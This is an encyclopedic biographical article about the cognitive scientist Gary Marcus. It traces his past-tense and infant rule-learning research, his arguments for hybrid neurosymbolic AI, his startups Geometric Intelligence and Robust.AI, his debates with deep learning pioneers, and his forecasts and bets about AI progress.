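# Gary Marcus: his career from cognitive science to public criticism of AI

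## Research on children's language and The Algebraic Mind

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University and founder of two artificial intelligence companies. He is best known for his public criticism of deep learning and of the large language models behind today's chatbots. That criticism rests on an argument about children's grammar that he first made in the 1990s.

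A *neural network* is a program made of connected numerical units that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections. Input units represent things like pixels, sounds or words. They feed one or more layers of "hidden" units, which feed the output units. The usual learning method, *back-propagation*, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts each connection to reduce the error. *Deep learning* is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Marcus (2018) describes it in *Deep Learning* as "essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns". A *large language model* is a deep learning system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

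In psychology, *connectionism* is the view that neural networks can explain the mind. *Symbol manipulation* is computing with variables and rules, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. For example, the equation y = x + 2 works for any value of x, including numbers nobody has tried. *Nativism* is the view that important parts of the mind's structure are inborn. Marcus is a nativist and defends symbol manipulation, though he has never denied that the brain is some kind of network.

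### Education and university posts

In the preface to his first book, *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus (2001) traces his interest in cognitive science to a computer program he wrote in high school, which was supposed to translate Latin into English but mostly failed. He studied cognitive science at Hampshire College in Massachusetts. Around the time he started there, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), the two volumes that made connectionism a movement. Marcus was an early enthusiast and found a summer job building connectionist models of human memory. Then he heard the psychologist Steven Pinker lecture on the English past tense, and went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to work with him. He received his doctorate there in 1993 with a thesis on rules and exceptions in word endings.

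Marcus was an assistant professor at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, when he wrote *Why do children say “breaked”?* (1996), and had moved to NYU by January 1999. Edge, an online science magazine, listed him in the mid-2010s as professor of psychology and neural science. By 2020 he was an emeritus professor, "perhaps the youngest" at NYU, according to a speaker's biography from MIT Technology Review.

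### Why children say "goed"

English has about 180 irregular verbs. Children often use some of them correctly for months (*went*, *broke*) and then begin to say *goed* and *breaked* as well. Parents almost never talk like this, so children cannot be imitating them. The traditional explanation was that children discover a rule, "add -ed", and apply it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland showed in 1986 that errors like *growed* do not prove that children use a rule. They built a single network that had no rules and did not treat irregular verbs separately, and it made the same errors. Words that sound alike share units in such a network, so learning that *glow* becomes *glowed* strengthens the connections from the sound "ow" to the sound "owed" and makes the network more likely to produce *growed* from *grow*. Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince criticized the model in 1988, and Marcus joined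 the dispute on their side.

Their alternative, as Marcus sums it up, combines a memory with a rule. Speakers store irregular forms such as *sang*, and retrieving one blocks the rule. When a child fails to retrieve *sang*, the rule applies and the child says *singed*. Children err more than adults simply because they have heard each irregular verb less often. Both accounts predict errors but differ on what makes them more or less common. If the network account is right, children should make more errors on irregular verbs as they learn more regular ones, especially when the irregular verbs sound like regular verbs. Under the memory-and-rule account, the error rate should depend only on how strongly the child remembers the irregular form.

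In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker, Ullman and colleagues examined 11,521 irregular past-tense forms in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5 percent. (Marcus's 1996 summary gives 4.2 percent for the preschoolers and 1 percent for fourth-graders.) The error rate did not rise with the number or proportion of regular verbs in the child's vocabulary or the parents' speech. The errors began at about the time children started to mark regular verbs reliably for past tense. One boy, Adam, marked them 8 percent of the time before his first errors and 73 percent afterward. Children made fewer errors on verbs their parents used often. They also made somewhat fewer errors on verbs that sounded like other irregular verbs, and similarity to regular verbs did not detectably increase errors.

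These findings are not equally strong. The link with parental frequency had an average correlation of −0.34 and pointed the right way in 18 of 19 children, but any sensible network would also learn frequent verbs better. The protective effect of similar irregulars averaged a tiny −0.08. German was more awkward for the connectionists, because a learner that follows the majority shouldn't treat a rare ending as the default. The plural ending *-s* applies to fewer than 10 percent of German nouns, yet speakers use it for names, borrowed words and imitations of noises. Connectionists can answer that a network could learn to treat all words outside a few tight clusters of similar words alike, however rare the examples. That answer depends on whether German plurals cluster tightly enough.

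In a 1995 paper, Marcus argued that children make errors on English plurals and past tenses at similar rates, although a larger share of nouns than verbs is regular, and that a network should therefore do worse on nouns. *Overregularization in English Plural and Past Tense Inflectional Morphology*, a critical response, describes two opposing effects. It says that the larger share of regular nouns increases errors on nouns, but that young children know proportionately more irregular nouns than irregular verbs, and familiarity with a particular noun reduces errors on it.

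Maratsos (2000), in *More overregularizations after all*, questioned the low error rate. A few very common verbs, which children master early, dominate recordings of their speech, so the overall rate can stay low even while a child still treats *breaked* as an acceptable alternative to *broke*. In the records of three children, Abe, Adam and Sarah, Maratsos found long periods of substantial overregularization, running from about age two and a half to five. On the blocking account, *breaked* is a slip by a child who knows better, but years of slips on the same verb look more like a child who has two forms and hasn't yet chosen between them. The finding is evidence against blocking, though it does not show that a single network produces both forms.

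### Rules in seven-month-old infants

Children who can talk have already heard years of English, so it is hard to tell which experience taught them what. In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (*Science*, 1999), Marcus, Vijayan, Bandi Rao and colleagues used an invented language instead. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" with one pattern, either ABA (*ga ti ga*, *li na li*) or ABB (*ga ti ti*, *li na na*). Then a loudspeaker beside a flashing light repeated sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo fe wo* or *wo fe fe*. An observer timed how long the infant kept looking toward it, because infants tend to look longer at what is unfamiliar.

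| Experiment | Patterns | Infants who looked longer at the new pattern | Mean looking time, new and familiar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 15 of 16 | 9.0 and 6.3 seconds |
| 2 | ABA and ABB, with speech sounds controlled | 15 of 16 | 7.35 and 5.6 seconds |
| 3 | AAB and ABB | 16 of 16 | 8.5 and 6.4 seconds |

Experiment 2 ruled out the possibility that infants had learned a sequence of sound features, such as voiced–unvoiced–voiced, and experiment 3 that they were only noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row. Because every test syllable was new, the infants could not rely on which syllable usually follows which. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants have two learning tools, one that tracks statistics and another that extracts rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". They also ran a simulation with a simple recurrent network,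 designed by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman to process a sentence word by word and predict the next word, but it could not tell the two patterns apart.

Within a year, other researchers had proposed at least nine models of the result. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the 2001 book, Marcus reviewed them and found that the successful ones contained an operation that applies to every instance of a variable. In Mark Seidenberg and Elman's model, an outside training signal indicated whether two syllables were the same. Thomas Shultz gave each position in the sentence its own unit, which acted as a variable, with its activity level as the value. The clearest evidence came from Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus, whose network matched the infants when it had a memory register and a comparison function, but not without them.

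Connectionists could fairly reply that this makes the thesis hard to refute. Detecting that two sounds are the same may be an ordinary perceptual ability, shaped by seven months of listening, and calling it a rule over variables adds little. One model was also an exception to the pattern. Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes gave Elman's network an extra hidden layer and froze some of its connections during the test. After learning ABA sentences, the network learned new ABA sentences faster than new ABB ones, with no variable built in. Marcus conceded that this was a real alternative account of the 1999 data and responded with a new experiment. The Altmann–Dienes network predicted that after infants heard *wo fe wo*, they would look longer at *fe wo fe*, because the network had learned which syllable tends to come last. The infants looked longer at *fe wo wo*, as the rule predicts.

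Later work supports the original result less well than its textbook status suggests. Marcus, Fernandes and Johnson (2007) found that infants extract these patterns from musical tones and animal sounds better if they have first heard them in speech, which is odd if the ability is a general algebra of the mind. In 2019 Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams pooled 63 experiments and found that infants do learn such patterns, chiefly from stimuli that mean something to them. In *Marcus et al. (1999) revisited*, Geambașu, van Renswoude and colleagues set out to extend the experiment and then to replicate it closely. The close replication, conducted in four laboratories with 96 seven-month-olds and the original recordings, found no difference in looking time between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Infants can probably pick up repetition patterns in some conditions, but the original result of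 46 out of 48 now looks very lucky.

### The argument of The Algebraic Mind

In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus turned these disputes into a general claim about what a mind needs. He objected to one popular family of neural networks, multilayer perceptrons that start with little structure and learn by back-propagation, but wrote, "I am not an anti-connectionist." He split symbol manipulation into three hypotheses, each of which could be true or false independently of the others: the mind represents abstract relationships between variables, it builds structured representations out of smaller ones, and it distinguishes individuals from kinds. He said he could not prove any of them, only show that they fit the facts and that the rival hypotheses so far did not.

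Marcus illustrates the first hypothesis with an example he has returned to ever since. Suppose someone sees four input–output pairs: 1010 goes with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110, and 0000 with 0000. What goes with 1111? Marcus asked people informally, and nearly all of them answered 1111. He also trained a multilayer network, with one unit per digit, on inputs ending in 0. When he tested it on 1111, it generally output 1110.

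The reason lies in how back-propagation changes a connection. For a connection from unit *i* to unit *j* the change is, in essence,

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of the sending unit, $\delta_j$ is the error signal at the receiving unit and $\eta$ is a constant that sets the speed of learning.

1. In every training example the fourth input digit is 0, so $a_4 = 0$. The product is zero, and the connections leaving that input unit never change. The network learns nothing about what a 1 there would mean.
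2. The correct fourth output digit is also 0 every time. The connections into the fourth output unit therefore adjust until that unit stays off.
3. The error signal at the fourth output unit depends on that unit's own target and on no other output. That the first three digits are being copied has no bearing on it.
4. The hidden units are common to all the outputs, but the network still has to learn the last step, from hidden units to the fourth output, separately. Extra hidden units do not help.

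To test whether the network failed only because one input unit had never been used in training, Marcus added a switch that set it to either copy a number or invert it (1110 becomes 0001). He trained it to invert all sixteen possible numbers, which gave it ample training on both values of the fourth digit, but to copy only the numbers ending in 0. The network still failed to copy 1111, so its training in copying the other digits had not transferred to the fourth.

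Marcus made clear that the network makes no mathematical error. In the training data the chance of a final 1 is zero, and the network extends that pattern correctly. A person who sees the four digits as one number to copy extends a different pattern, but nothing in the data shows that all four columns should be treated the same way. That assumption must be supplied in advance, as it is in all the designs that avoid the failure.

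The simplest way to make a network copy numbers is to represent the whole number as the amount of activity in one unit. A single connection of strength 1.0 can then copy any number. But such a network can learn almost nothing else. It could never learn a telephone directory, because the output bears no regular relation to the input. A digital computer copies by doing the same operation in parallel on every digit. Marcus guessed that the brain has something similar, with registers to hold values and a set of basic instructions that work on whatever the registers contain. Keith Holyoak and John Hummel got a network to generalize the copying task by representing a variable and its value as units that fire in the same rhythm.

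Twenty years later, *Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2021) found that convolutional networks, a more ordinary design, can also do the task. It used five-digit numbers, with even numbers for training and odd ones for testing. Convolutional networks use the same connection strengths at every position, so what they learn about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Transformers, the design behind large language models, likewise apply the same connections at every position in a text. Sharing connections does not remove every difficulty. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) examines a related problem, in which a program must judge whether a word consists of two identical letters, some of which never appeared in training. Success depends on the training procedure and on how the programmer encodes the letters, and with some encodings it is impossible to tell the matching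 pairs from the others.

Marcus's specific claim has held up. Later researchers also found that a standard multilayer perceptron with one unit per digit cannot do this. The two sides still disagree about what the result shows. Connectionists see a convolutional network as a neural network that learned to copy from examples, which they think answers the objection. On Marcus's definition, a network designed to treat all positions alike has an operation over variables built in, which is what he said was needed. Both descriptions of the network are accurate, but Marcus's definition makes his position harder to refute than it sounds, because neural networks can keep improving indefinitely without contradicting it. In his newsletter, Marcus recalls that a peer reviewer called the original result a "terrorist attack on connectionism", and that the field took two decades to accept the central point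 under the name *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a system learned from and those it meets in use.

The second hypothesis concerns structure. "The book that is on the table" and "the table that is on the book" contain the same elements, so a network that only switches on units for *book*, *table* and *on* represents them identically. Marcus proposed that the brain stores each such fact in its own small branching template, a "treelet", with slots for the parts. He admitted that he could not say how the brain would operate on treelets, and he left generalization (penguins are birds, birds have gizzards, so penguins have gizzards) to a separate, unspecified mechanism.

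For the third, the distinction between individuals and kinds, Marcus relied on an experiment by the psychologist Cristina Sorrentino. She showed three-year-olds a toy bear wearing a bib and told them, "This is Zavy." She then moved the bear, took off its bib and put the bib on an identical second bear in the first one's place. When asked for Zavy, the children pointed to the first bear. A network that Marcus trained on the task favored the second, which had Zavy's bib and location. The network's input units represented properties, and it could not track a particular bear as its properties changed. He thought learning could not supply this ability, because two identical bears give such a network identical input, and he concluded that the distinction between kinds and individuals must be innate. He suggested keeping a separate record for each individual, like an address book entry but with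 more flexible fields.

Marcus has since based a claim of foresight on this third hypothesis. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he traces his later call for hybrid AI systems to the 2001 book. According to Buteau, in *Lessons from Gary Marcus*, he also says there that the book already warned of overgeneralization in systems without reliable representations of individuals and kinds. *Hallucinations* are false statements that a language model produces as fluently as true ones. Marcus's favorite example, in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, is a chatbot's report that he owns a pet chicken called Henrietta.

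The book supports much of this claim. At the end of the chapter on structure, Marcus prefers treelets partly because storing all facts in one shared set of units risks "dramatic, inappropriate overgeneralization". The next chapter opens by noting that people who hear that Aunt Esther has won the lottery don't assume that Aunt Elaine has won it too. A few pages later, Marcus illustrates the difficulty for networks with two cats that a network cannot tell apart. He therefore described how a network might credit one individual with what is true of others like it, and Henrietta may well be a case of that. But neither passage mentions hallucination, and the models he was criticizing were small simulations of human memory and perception. It would be accurate to say that he identified in 2001 a weakness that could produce hallucinations, but the passages don't show that he predicted the hallucinations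 of chatbots.

### Popular books

Over the next decade Marcus wrote mainly for general readers. In *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) he defended nativism and tried to explain how a small number of genes can build an intricate brain. The philosophers Matteo Mameli and David Papineau thought his nativism was the most sophisticated available, but objected that in meeting the anti-nativists' arguments he had given up so much of what made nativism distinctive that both sides would do better to drop the label. In *Kluge* (2008) he described the mind as a clumsy, makeshift product of evolution, with unreliable memory as a main example. The review *Gary Marcus’s Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* criticizes him for measuring people against a perfect machine without considering whether a limitation might be useful. It cites a network that ended up learning more because it started with a small memory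 that grew. *Guitar Zero* (2012), about learning an instrument as an adult, became a *New York Times* bestseller.

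## Companies and disputes with deep learning researchers, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs, with a neural network that had 60 million adjustable connections and learned from about a million labeled pictures. By November deep learning was on the front page of *The New York Times*. Within days Marcus published a skeptical article in *The New Yorker*, calling the technique "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines". He wrote that it had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and would struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to". Over the next ten years he founded companies to build something better and argued with people who thought deep learning was enough.

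### Geometric Intelligence and Uber

Marcus founded his first company, Geometric Intelligence, with Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning professor at Cambridge; Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist at the University of Central Florida; and Douglas Bemis, a neurolinguist (Robotics 24/7, *Uber Launches AI Lab, Buys Geometric Intelligence*). Some accounts date the company to 2015, but techyes (2016) gives October 2014. The earlier date fits better with Metz's *Uber Buys a Mysterious Startup to Make Itself an AI Company* (2016), which described the company as two years old in December 2016.

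The company's selling point was learning from little data. Ghahramani said in MIT Technology Review's *Can This Man Make AI More Human?* (2015) that this was attractive because nobody can let a robot fall over a million times to learn to walk. Marcus told the magazine that his team's algorithms could generalize, crudely, from a few examples and had clearly beaten deep learning on several tasks at which it excels. He would not describe the products, because he feared a company like Google would pick up the ideas behind them.

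Uber bought Geometric Intelligence on December 5, 2016 for an undisclosed sum. Marinova (2016), in *Uber Just Bought a Startup You’ve Never Heard Of*, reported that the company's value lay in its 15 staff and that it had never published research or offered a product. Outsiders therefore had no way to check its work. Marcus became head of the new Uber AI Labs, which Bloomberg Law's *Uber Creates AI Lab, Buying Startup Geometric Intelligence* (2016) expected to work on matching drivers with passengers and on self-driving cars. On March 8, 2017 he announced that he was stepping down to become a special adviser, as reported in Fortune's *Head of Uber’s Artificial Intelligence Labs Steps Down After Four Months* (2017), though he had held the job for only three months. Ghahramani, whom Uber named chief scientist the following week, took over the lab.

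Research at Uber's AI lab included Stanley's work on neuroevolution, which *[Uber] Massive lay off at Uber AI* (2020) singles out. Neuroevolution trains neural networks by random variation and selection, so it is not an alternative to them. Uber closed the lab in May 2020, after the pandemic had cut its rides business by 80 percent in a month, according to Fortune (2020). The closure is not evidence for or against the research.

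Marcus mentioned one technical finding from Geometric Intelligence in his 2018 paper on deep learning's limits. His team had seen a game-playing network do badly on a slalom game after small changes to the game. He gave no numbers, and the finding concerned the limits of deep learning rather than the abilities of the company's own algorithms.

### Robust.AI

In 2019 Marcus founded his second company, Robust.AI, and became its chief executive. His co-founders were Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who co-invented the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Mohamed Amer, Anthony Jules and Henrik Christensen. Crowe (2019) reports in *Robust AI building common sense toolbox for robots* that they planned to build a general-purpose "cognitive engine" combining deep learning with symbol manipulation, and to license it to robot makers. Christensen gave the example of a vision system that cannot tell whether an object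 is a bed or a couch. If the robot knows it is in a living room, the object is probably a couch. Christensen hoped to have a prototype within a year.

In October 2020 the company raised $15 million, bringing its total funding to $22.5 million. The press release, *Robust.AI Raises 22.5 Million*, still promised a cognitive engine. By March 2022 Marcus was executive chairman. That June *Robust.AI Unveils Software Suite Grace™ & Hardware Product Carter™* (2022) named Jules as chief executive and announced two warehouse products, a robotic cart and a program for coordinating people and robots. Marcus had evidently left by May 2025, since a company presentation, *Collaborative productivity is within reach* (2025), omits him from its founding and leadership team.

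The company's main business is now its cart, Carter, which uses cameras to steer itself around warehouses and which workers can also push by hand. More than 100 were in use by August 2026, with customers including DHL's logistics arm, according to *Robust.AI Appoints Marin Tchakarov CEO as Orders for Carter Mobile Robot Soar* (2026). The company no longer mentions the general-purpose engine when it describes itself.

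Robust.AI does not seem to have published any test in which a hybrid system beat a plain neural network. This is only weak evidence against Marcus's theory, because startups change their products for many reasons. But he had two strong teams and outside funding, and his case still depends on systems that others built.

### The case for hybrid systems

*Neurosymbolic AI* combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. Marcus made his fullest early case for it in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), which listed ten limits of deep learning "thus far". Much of his evidence came from other laboratories. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. One model correctly named John Elway as the quarterback in a Super Bowl, then switched to "Jeff Dean" after the researchers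 inserted a made-up sentence about Dean. A system from the AI company DeepMind seemed to have learned that the best way to win the video game Breakout is to tunnel through the wall. But researchers at another company, Vicarious, found that a more advanced version failed when they changed the height of the paddle.

Marcus traced many of these failures to the weakness he had found in the 1990s with his copying task. Networks did well on cases close to their training data and badly on cases further away. He compared deep learning to a power screwdriver, which is useful for some jobs while others need a hammer. He wanted to keep it for perception and use symbol manipulation for inference.

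The paper is now a historical document, and several of its limits no longer hold.

| Limit in 2018 | Marcus's example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot learn an abstraction from a definition | A *schmister* is a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Gone. Models use a new word correctly after one definition, though training them still takes far more text than any child hears |
| Cannot draw open-ended inferences | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Gone for questions like this one |
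| No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Clauses inside other clauses | Gone in practice. Models write long programs with many nested parts |
| Cannot inherently tell causes from correlations | Children's height and vocabulary grow together | Disputed. Models answer many causal questions, perhaps by drawing on what people have written about causes |
| Opaque | Nobody can say what most units in a network do | Partly remains. Researchers can now trace some of a model's internal steps |
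| Answers not fully trustworthy | Defaced stop signs read as speed limits | Remains, though errors are rarer |
| Hard to engineer with | No guarantee of performance on new data | Remains |

Most of the limits that networks have overcome were on what they could do at all. The remaining limits concern how far anyone can rely on them, which was the theme of *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), which Marcus wrote with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at NYU. Davis and Marcus called for "deep understanding", meaning that a system should be able to look at any scene and answer questions about who, what, where, why, when and how.

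Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, turned this into a research program. His aim was "robust" intelligence, which would apply what it knows as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult does. He proposed four steps:

1. Build hybrid architectures that join deep learning to symbol manipulation.
2. Give them knowledge on a large scale, some of it abstract and causal.
3. Give them ways to reason with that knowledge.
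4. Have them build "cognitive models", internal records of what exists in a situation, and update these as the situation changes.

A video game already does the last of these in a small way when it tracks a character's location, health and possessions. OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-2, had no such explicit record. Given a prompt in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. Marcus's central claim was that AI systems without detailed internal models "will forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right without understanding what is going on.

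He was arguing partly against Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Sutton had written in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI, general methods that exploit more computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Marcus answered that Sutton's examples, such as board games and speech recognition, were closed problems, whereas everyday language and common sense are open-ended. The distinction was fair in 2020, but it looks much weaker now, because GPT-2's successors learned to solve the frog-counting problem with the same basic design and vastly more text and computing power.

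Large language models may have formed cognitive models of their own. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict legal moves, and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. If large language models do something similar, Marcus was right that they need internal models but wrong that getting them would take "a more fundamental rethink". He would reply that such models are patchy, and that one small network trained on one board game can't show otherwise.

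In March 2022, Marcus published his best-known essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in Nautilus. Researchers at OpenAI had found *scaling laws*, regular improvements in a language model's predictions as its size and training data grow. Marcus objected that predicting words is not comprehension, and that these laws are only observed trends, which might stop. He wrote that progress on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense was already starting to falter. He also noted that a purely symbolic program had outscored the best deep learning entry three to one in a 2021 competition in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

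ChatGPT appeared eight months later. In the essay, Marcus had doubted a forecast by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that computers would read legal documents and give medical advice within a few years. People now use them for both every day. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the 2018 paper he had associated with humanlike flexibility in solving unfamiliar problems. He did argue this there, and he can add that much of the progress in reasoning since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and outside tools, not just from more text. But reinforcement learning on a neural network is still deep learning, and he wrote in the title that deep learning, not scaling, was hitting a wall.

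### The replies from Bengio, LeCun and Hinton

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Of the three, Bengio took Marcus's argument most seriously and debated him in Montreal on December 23, 2019.

Marcus and Bengio agreed on many points. Bengio had written that year that existing methods "seem weak when they are required to generalize beyond the training distribution", and Marcus quoted the line approvingly. Both wanted machines capable of slow, deliberate reasoning, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, as well as the quick pattern recognition of System 1. Bengio even wanted networks to work with something like variables.

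Bengio rejected attaching an old-fashioned symbolic program to a network. He argued there and in a lecture earlier that month that such programs have to search through too many possibilities and handle uncertainty badly. They also treat every symbol as unrelated to every other, so a program can't apply what it knows about cats to dogs. In a neural network, similar things have similar patterns of activity, so what the network learns about one carries over to another. Bengio thought that researchers should keep this advantage and develop new kinds of network that could reason. He also considered the multilayer perceptron, the network Marcus criticized most often, out of date. Newer networks used *attention*, an operation that selects relevant items from a set and passes on their contents, which is much closer to looking up the value of a variable.

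Two months later Marcus wrote that he was "quite sympathetic" to several of Bengio's proposals but that "stronger medicine may be needed". Later evidence supports Bengio's view over Marcus's. Attention is the core of the transformer, and transformers overcame most of the failures Marcus described at the time.

LeCun's best reply concerned data. Most deep learning in 2018 used examples that people had labeled by hand, and LeCun wanted networks to learn from unlabeled material such as video, by predicting each frame from the one before. Marcus thought this useful but saw in it no advance toward open-ended inference. Language models learn in just this way, with words in place of frames, and open-ended inference is what they turned out to be good at. (LeCun has since become a prominent critic of language models himself.)

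After the "wall" essay, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning answered Marcus in the magazine *Noema*. They accepted that people manipulate symbols but denied that the ability has to be present from the start. They argued that children learn arithmetic and algebra from other people through years of effort, and that a network might learn symbolic reasoning from human language in a similar way. Marcus could point to his 1999 study, in which seven-month-olds seemed to extract rules long before school, but that evidence is weaker than it looked at the time.

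Hinton's opposition went deepest. In a 2015 talk he compared symbols to the aether, the medium that physicists once believed must fill space to carry light. Marcus recalls in the *Nautilus* essay that when he asked for clarification at the coffee break, Hinton told him to go away, and he complains that Hinton never gave a detailed argument. Hinton did give at least a short one. He said that because sentences go into a mind and sentences come out, people mistakenly assume that whatever lies between must be made of something like sentences, when there are only large patterns of neural activity. Language models have made his view more plausible, since they turn words into patterns of numbers at the first layer and back into words at the last. Hinton did less well as a forecaster. He told an audience in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform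 them within five years, and Marcus was justified in opening his essay with that prediction.

### Built in or learned

By 2022, Marcus, Bengio and LeCun all accepted that an intelligent machine must be able to do what symbol manipulation does. They still disagreed about whether engineers have to build in this ability or a network can learn it from examples.

Today's leading systems do not settle this dispute, because most of them can use tools. When asked to add up a long column of figures, a language model can write a short program and send it to an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and returns the total to the model. Marcus considers this combination a hybrid, because the interpreter is pure symbol manipulation, was not trained on examples, and makes the answer more reliable. He argued in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated him in this way.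 A defender of deep learning would reply that the network learned when to use the interpreter, what program to write and how to read the result. People use calculators too, and nobody concludes that they have calculators in their heads. Both descriptions are correct, because Marcus is describing the whole system and the defender is describing only the network inside it.

Marcus defines hybrid systems broadly. In the *Nautilus* essay, he counts DeepMind's AlphaGo as one, which is fair, since its programmers wrote the search through possible moves by hand. He also counts AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its designers built in ways of representing three-dimensional structure. But AlphaFold 3, in 2024, dropped much of that built-in geometry, worked more directly with the positions of atoms, and was more accurate on many tasks.

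Marcus had expected that a neural network could not manage long chains of exact reasoning by itself. A better test of this is to remove the symbolic program. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and reached the silver-medal standard. They relied on symbolic software, including Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of six and reached the gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language without a proof checker.

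*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yukang Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models process ABA and ABB patterns, the same kinds that Marcus had played to infants. It traced the models' answers to three stages inside the network. Some parts replaced the particular words with something like variables, others continued the pattern over those variables, and a third group looked up which word belonged in the next place. No engineer had designed these stages. Marcus can answer, as with convolutional networks, that the designers built in the means for them, but that concedes most of the practical dispute. If an ordinary transformer contains enough built-in symbol manipulation, deep learning researchers had what they needed by 2017, when the design appeared.

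The evidence has therefore gone against the claim that symbol manipulation must come as a separate, hand-built component. There is strong support for the more modest claim that networks work better alongside symbolic programs. For example, language models calculate more reliably when they can use an interpreter. Marcus made both claims in these years, often in the same article, and his critics mostly answered the first.

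## Newsletter, forecasts and bets since 2022

In May 2022, two months after the "wall" essay, Marcus started a Substack newsletter, first called *The Road to AI We Can Trust* and later *Marcus on AI*. It has tens of thousands of subscribers, and he often posts within a day or two of a new model or a piece of industry news. When ChatGPT came out that November, journalists wanted someone to explain its flaws, and Marcus had been writing mostly about such problems. Ezra Klein interviewed him for a *New York Times* podcast in January 2023. News outlets have continued to seek his views. PBS News' evening program asked him for comment when technology executives met President Trump in September 2026, in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). The political site Talking Points Memo refers readers to one of his posts and calls him "highly respected" in *More Questions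 About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*.

The newsletter also contains many predictions with dates attached. Some are about what AI systems can do, and others are about how reliable or profitable they are. His predictions about reliability have been much more accurate than those about capabilities or profits.

### Predictions about capability

In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not, and other people's pledges later raised the stake to $500,000. With Ernest Davis he set out five things that AI would be unable to do in 2029:

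1. watch a film and say accurately what is going on
2. read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
3. work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
4. reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
5. translate any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Musk would have won the bet if AI managed at least three of the five tasks. He never accepted it, which was fortunate for Marcus, because all the tasks except cooking look within reach with three years left.

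Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a similar bet from Marcus in December 2024. A panel of judges will decide whether AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will pay $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will pay $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even on average.

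| Task | Prospects, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without inventing anything | Good |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Good |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious falsehoods | Good, since models can look facts up |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Uncertain |
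| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Good, since software can check each citation |
| Reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Uncertain. Few human programmers would pass |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books with little or no human help | Poor |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human help | Poor |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Uncertain. Mathematics comes closest |
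| Translate any published proof into checkable form | Good |

Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win the bet. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, he needs everything else, including the discoveries. Marcus could win even if AI transformed programming, law and mathematics by the deadline. He is therefore still the favorite, though mostly because of how he and Brundage drew up the list.

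The last task in the bet requires translating the written argument, so a different proof of the same theorem would not count. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that in October 2026 Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the computer-checked proof OpenAI released with a result about fluid flow did not correspond to the written one.

Marcus's claims about the direction of the whole field have fared worse. In November 2024, after press reports that OpenAI's newest models were improving more slowly, he announced that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. On September 3, *The New York Times* published his essay "The Fever Dream of Imminent Superintelligence Is Finally Breaking". Marcus wrote that more data helps language models only up to a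 point and that even much larger ones "still don't fully understand the concepts they are exposed to". He recommended that researchers borrow from cognitive science instead.

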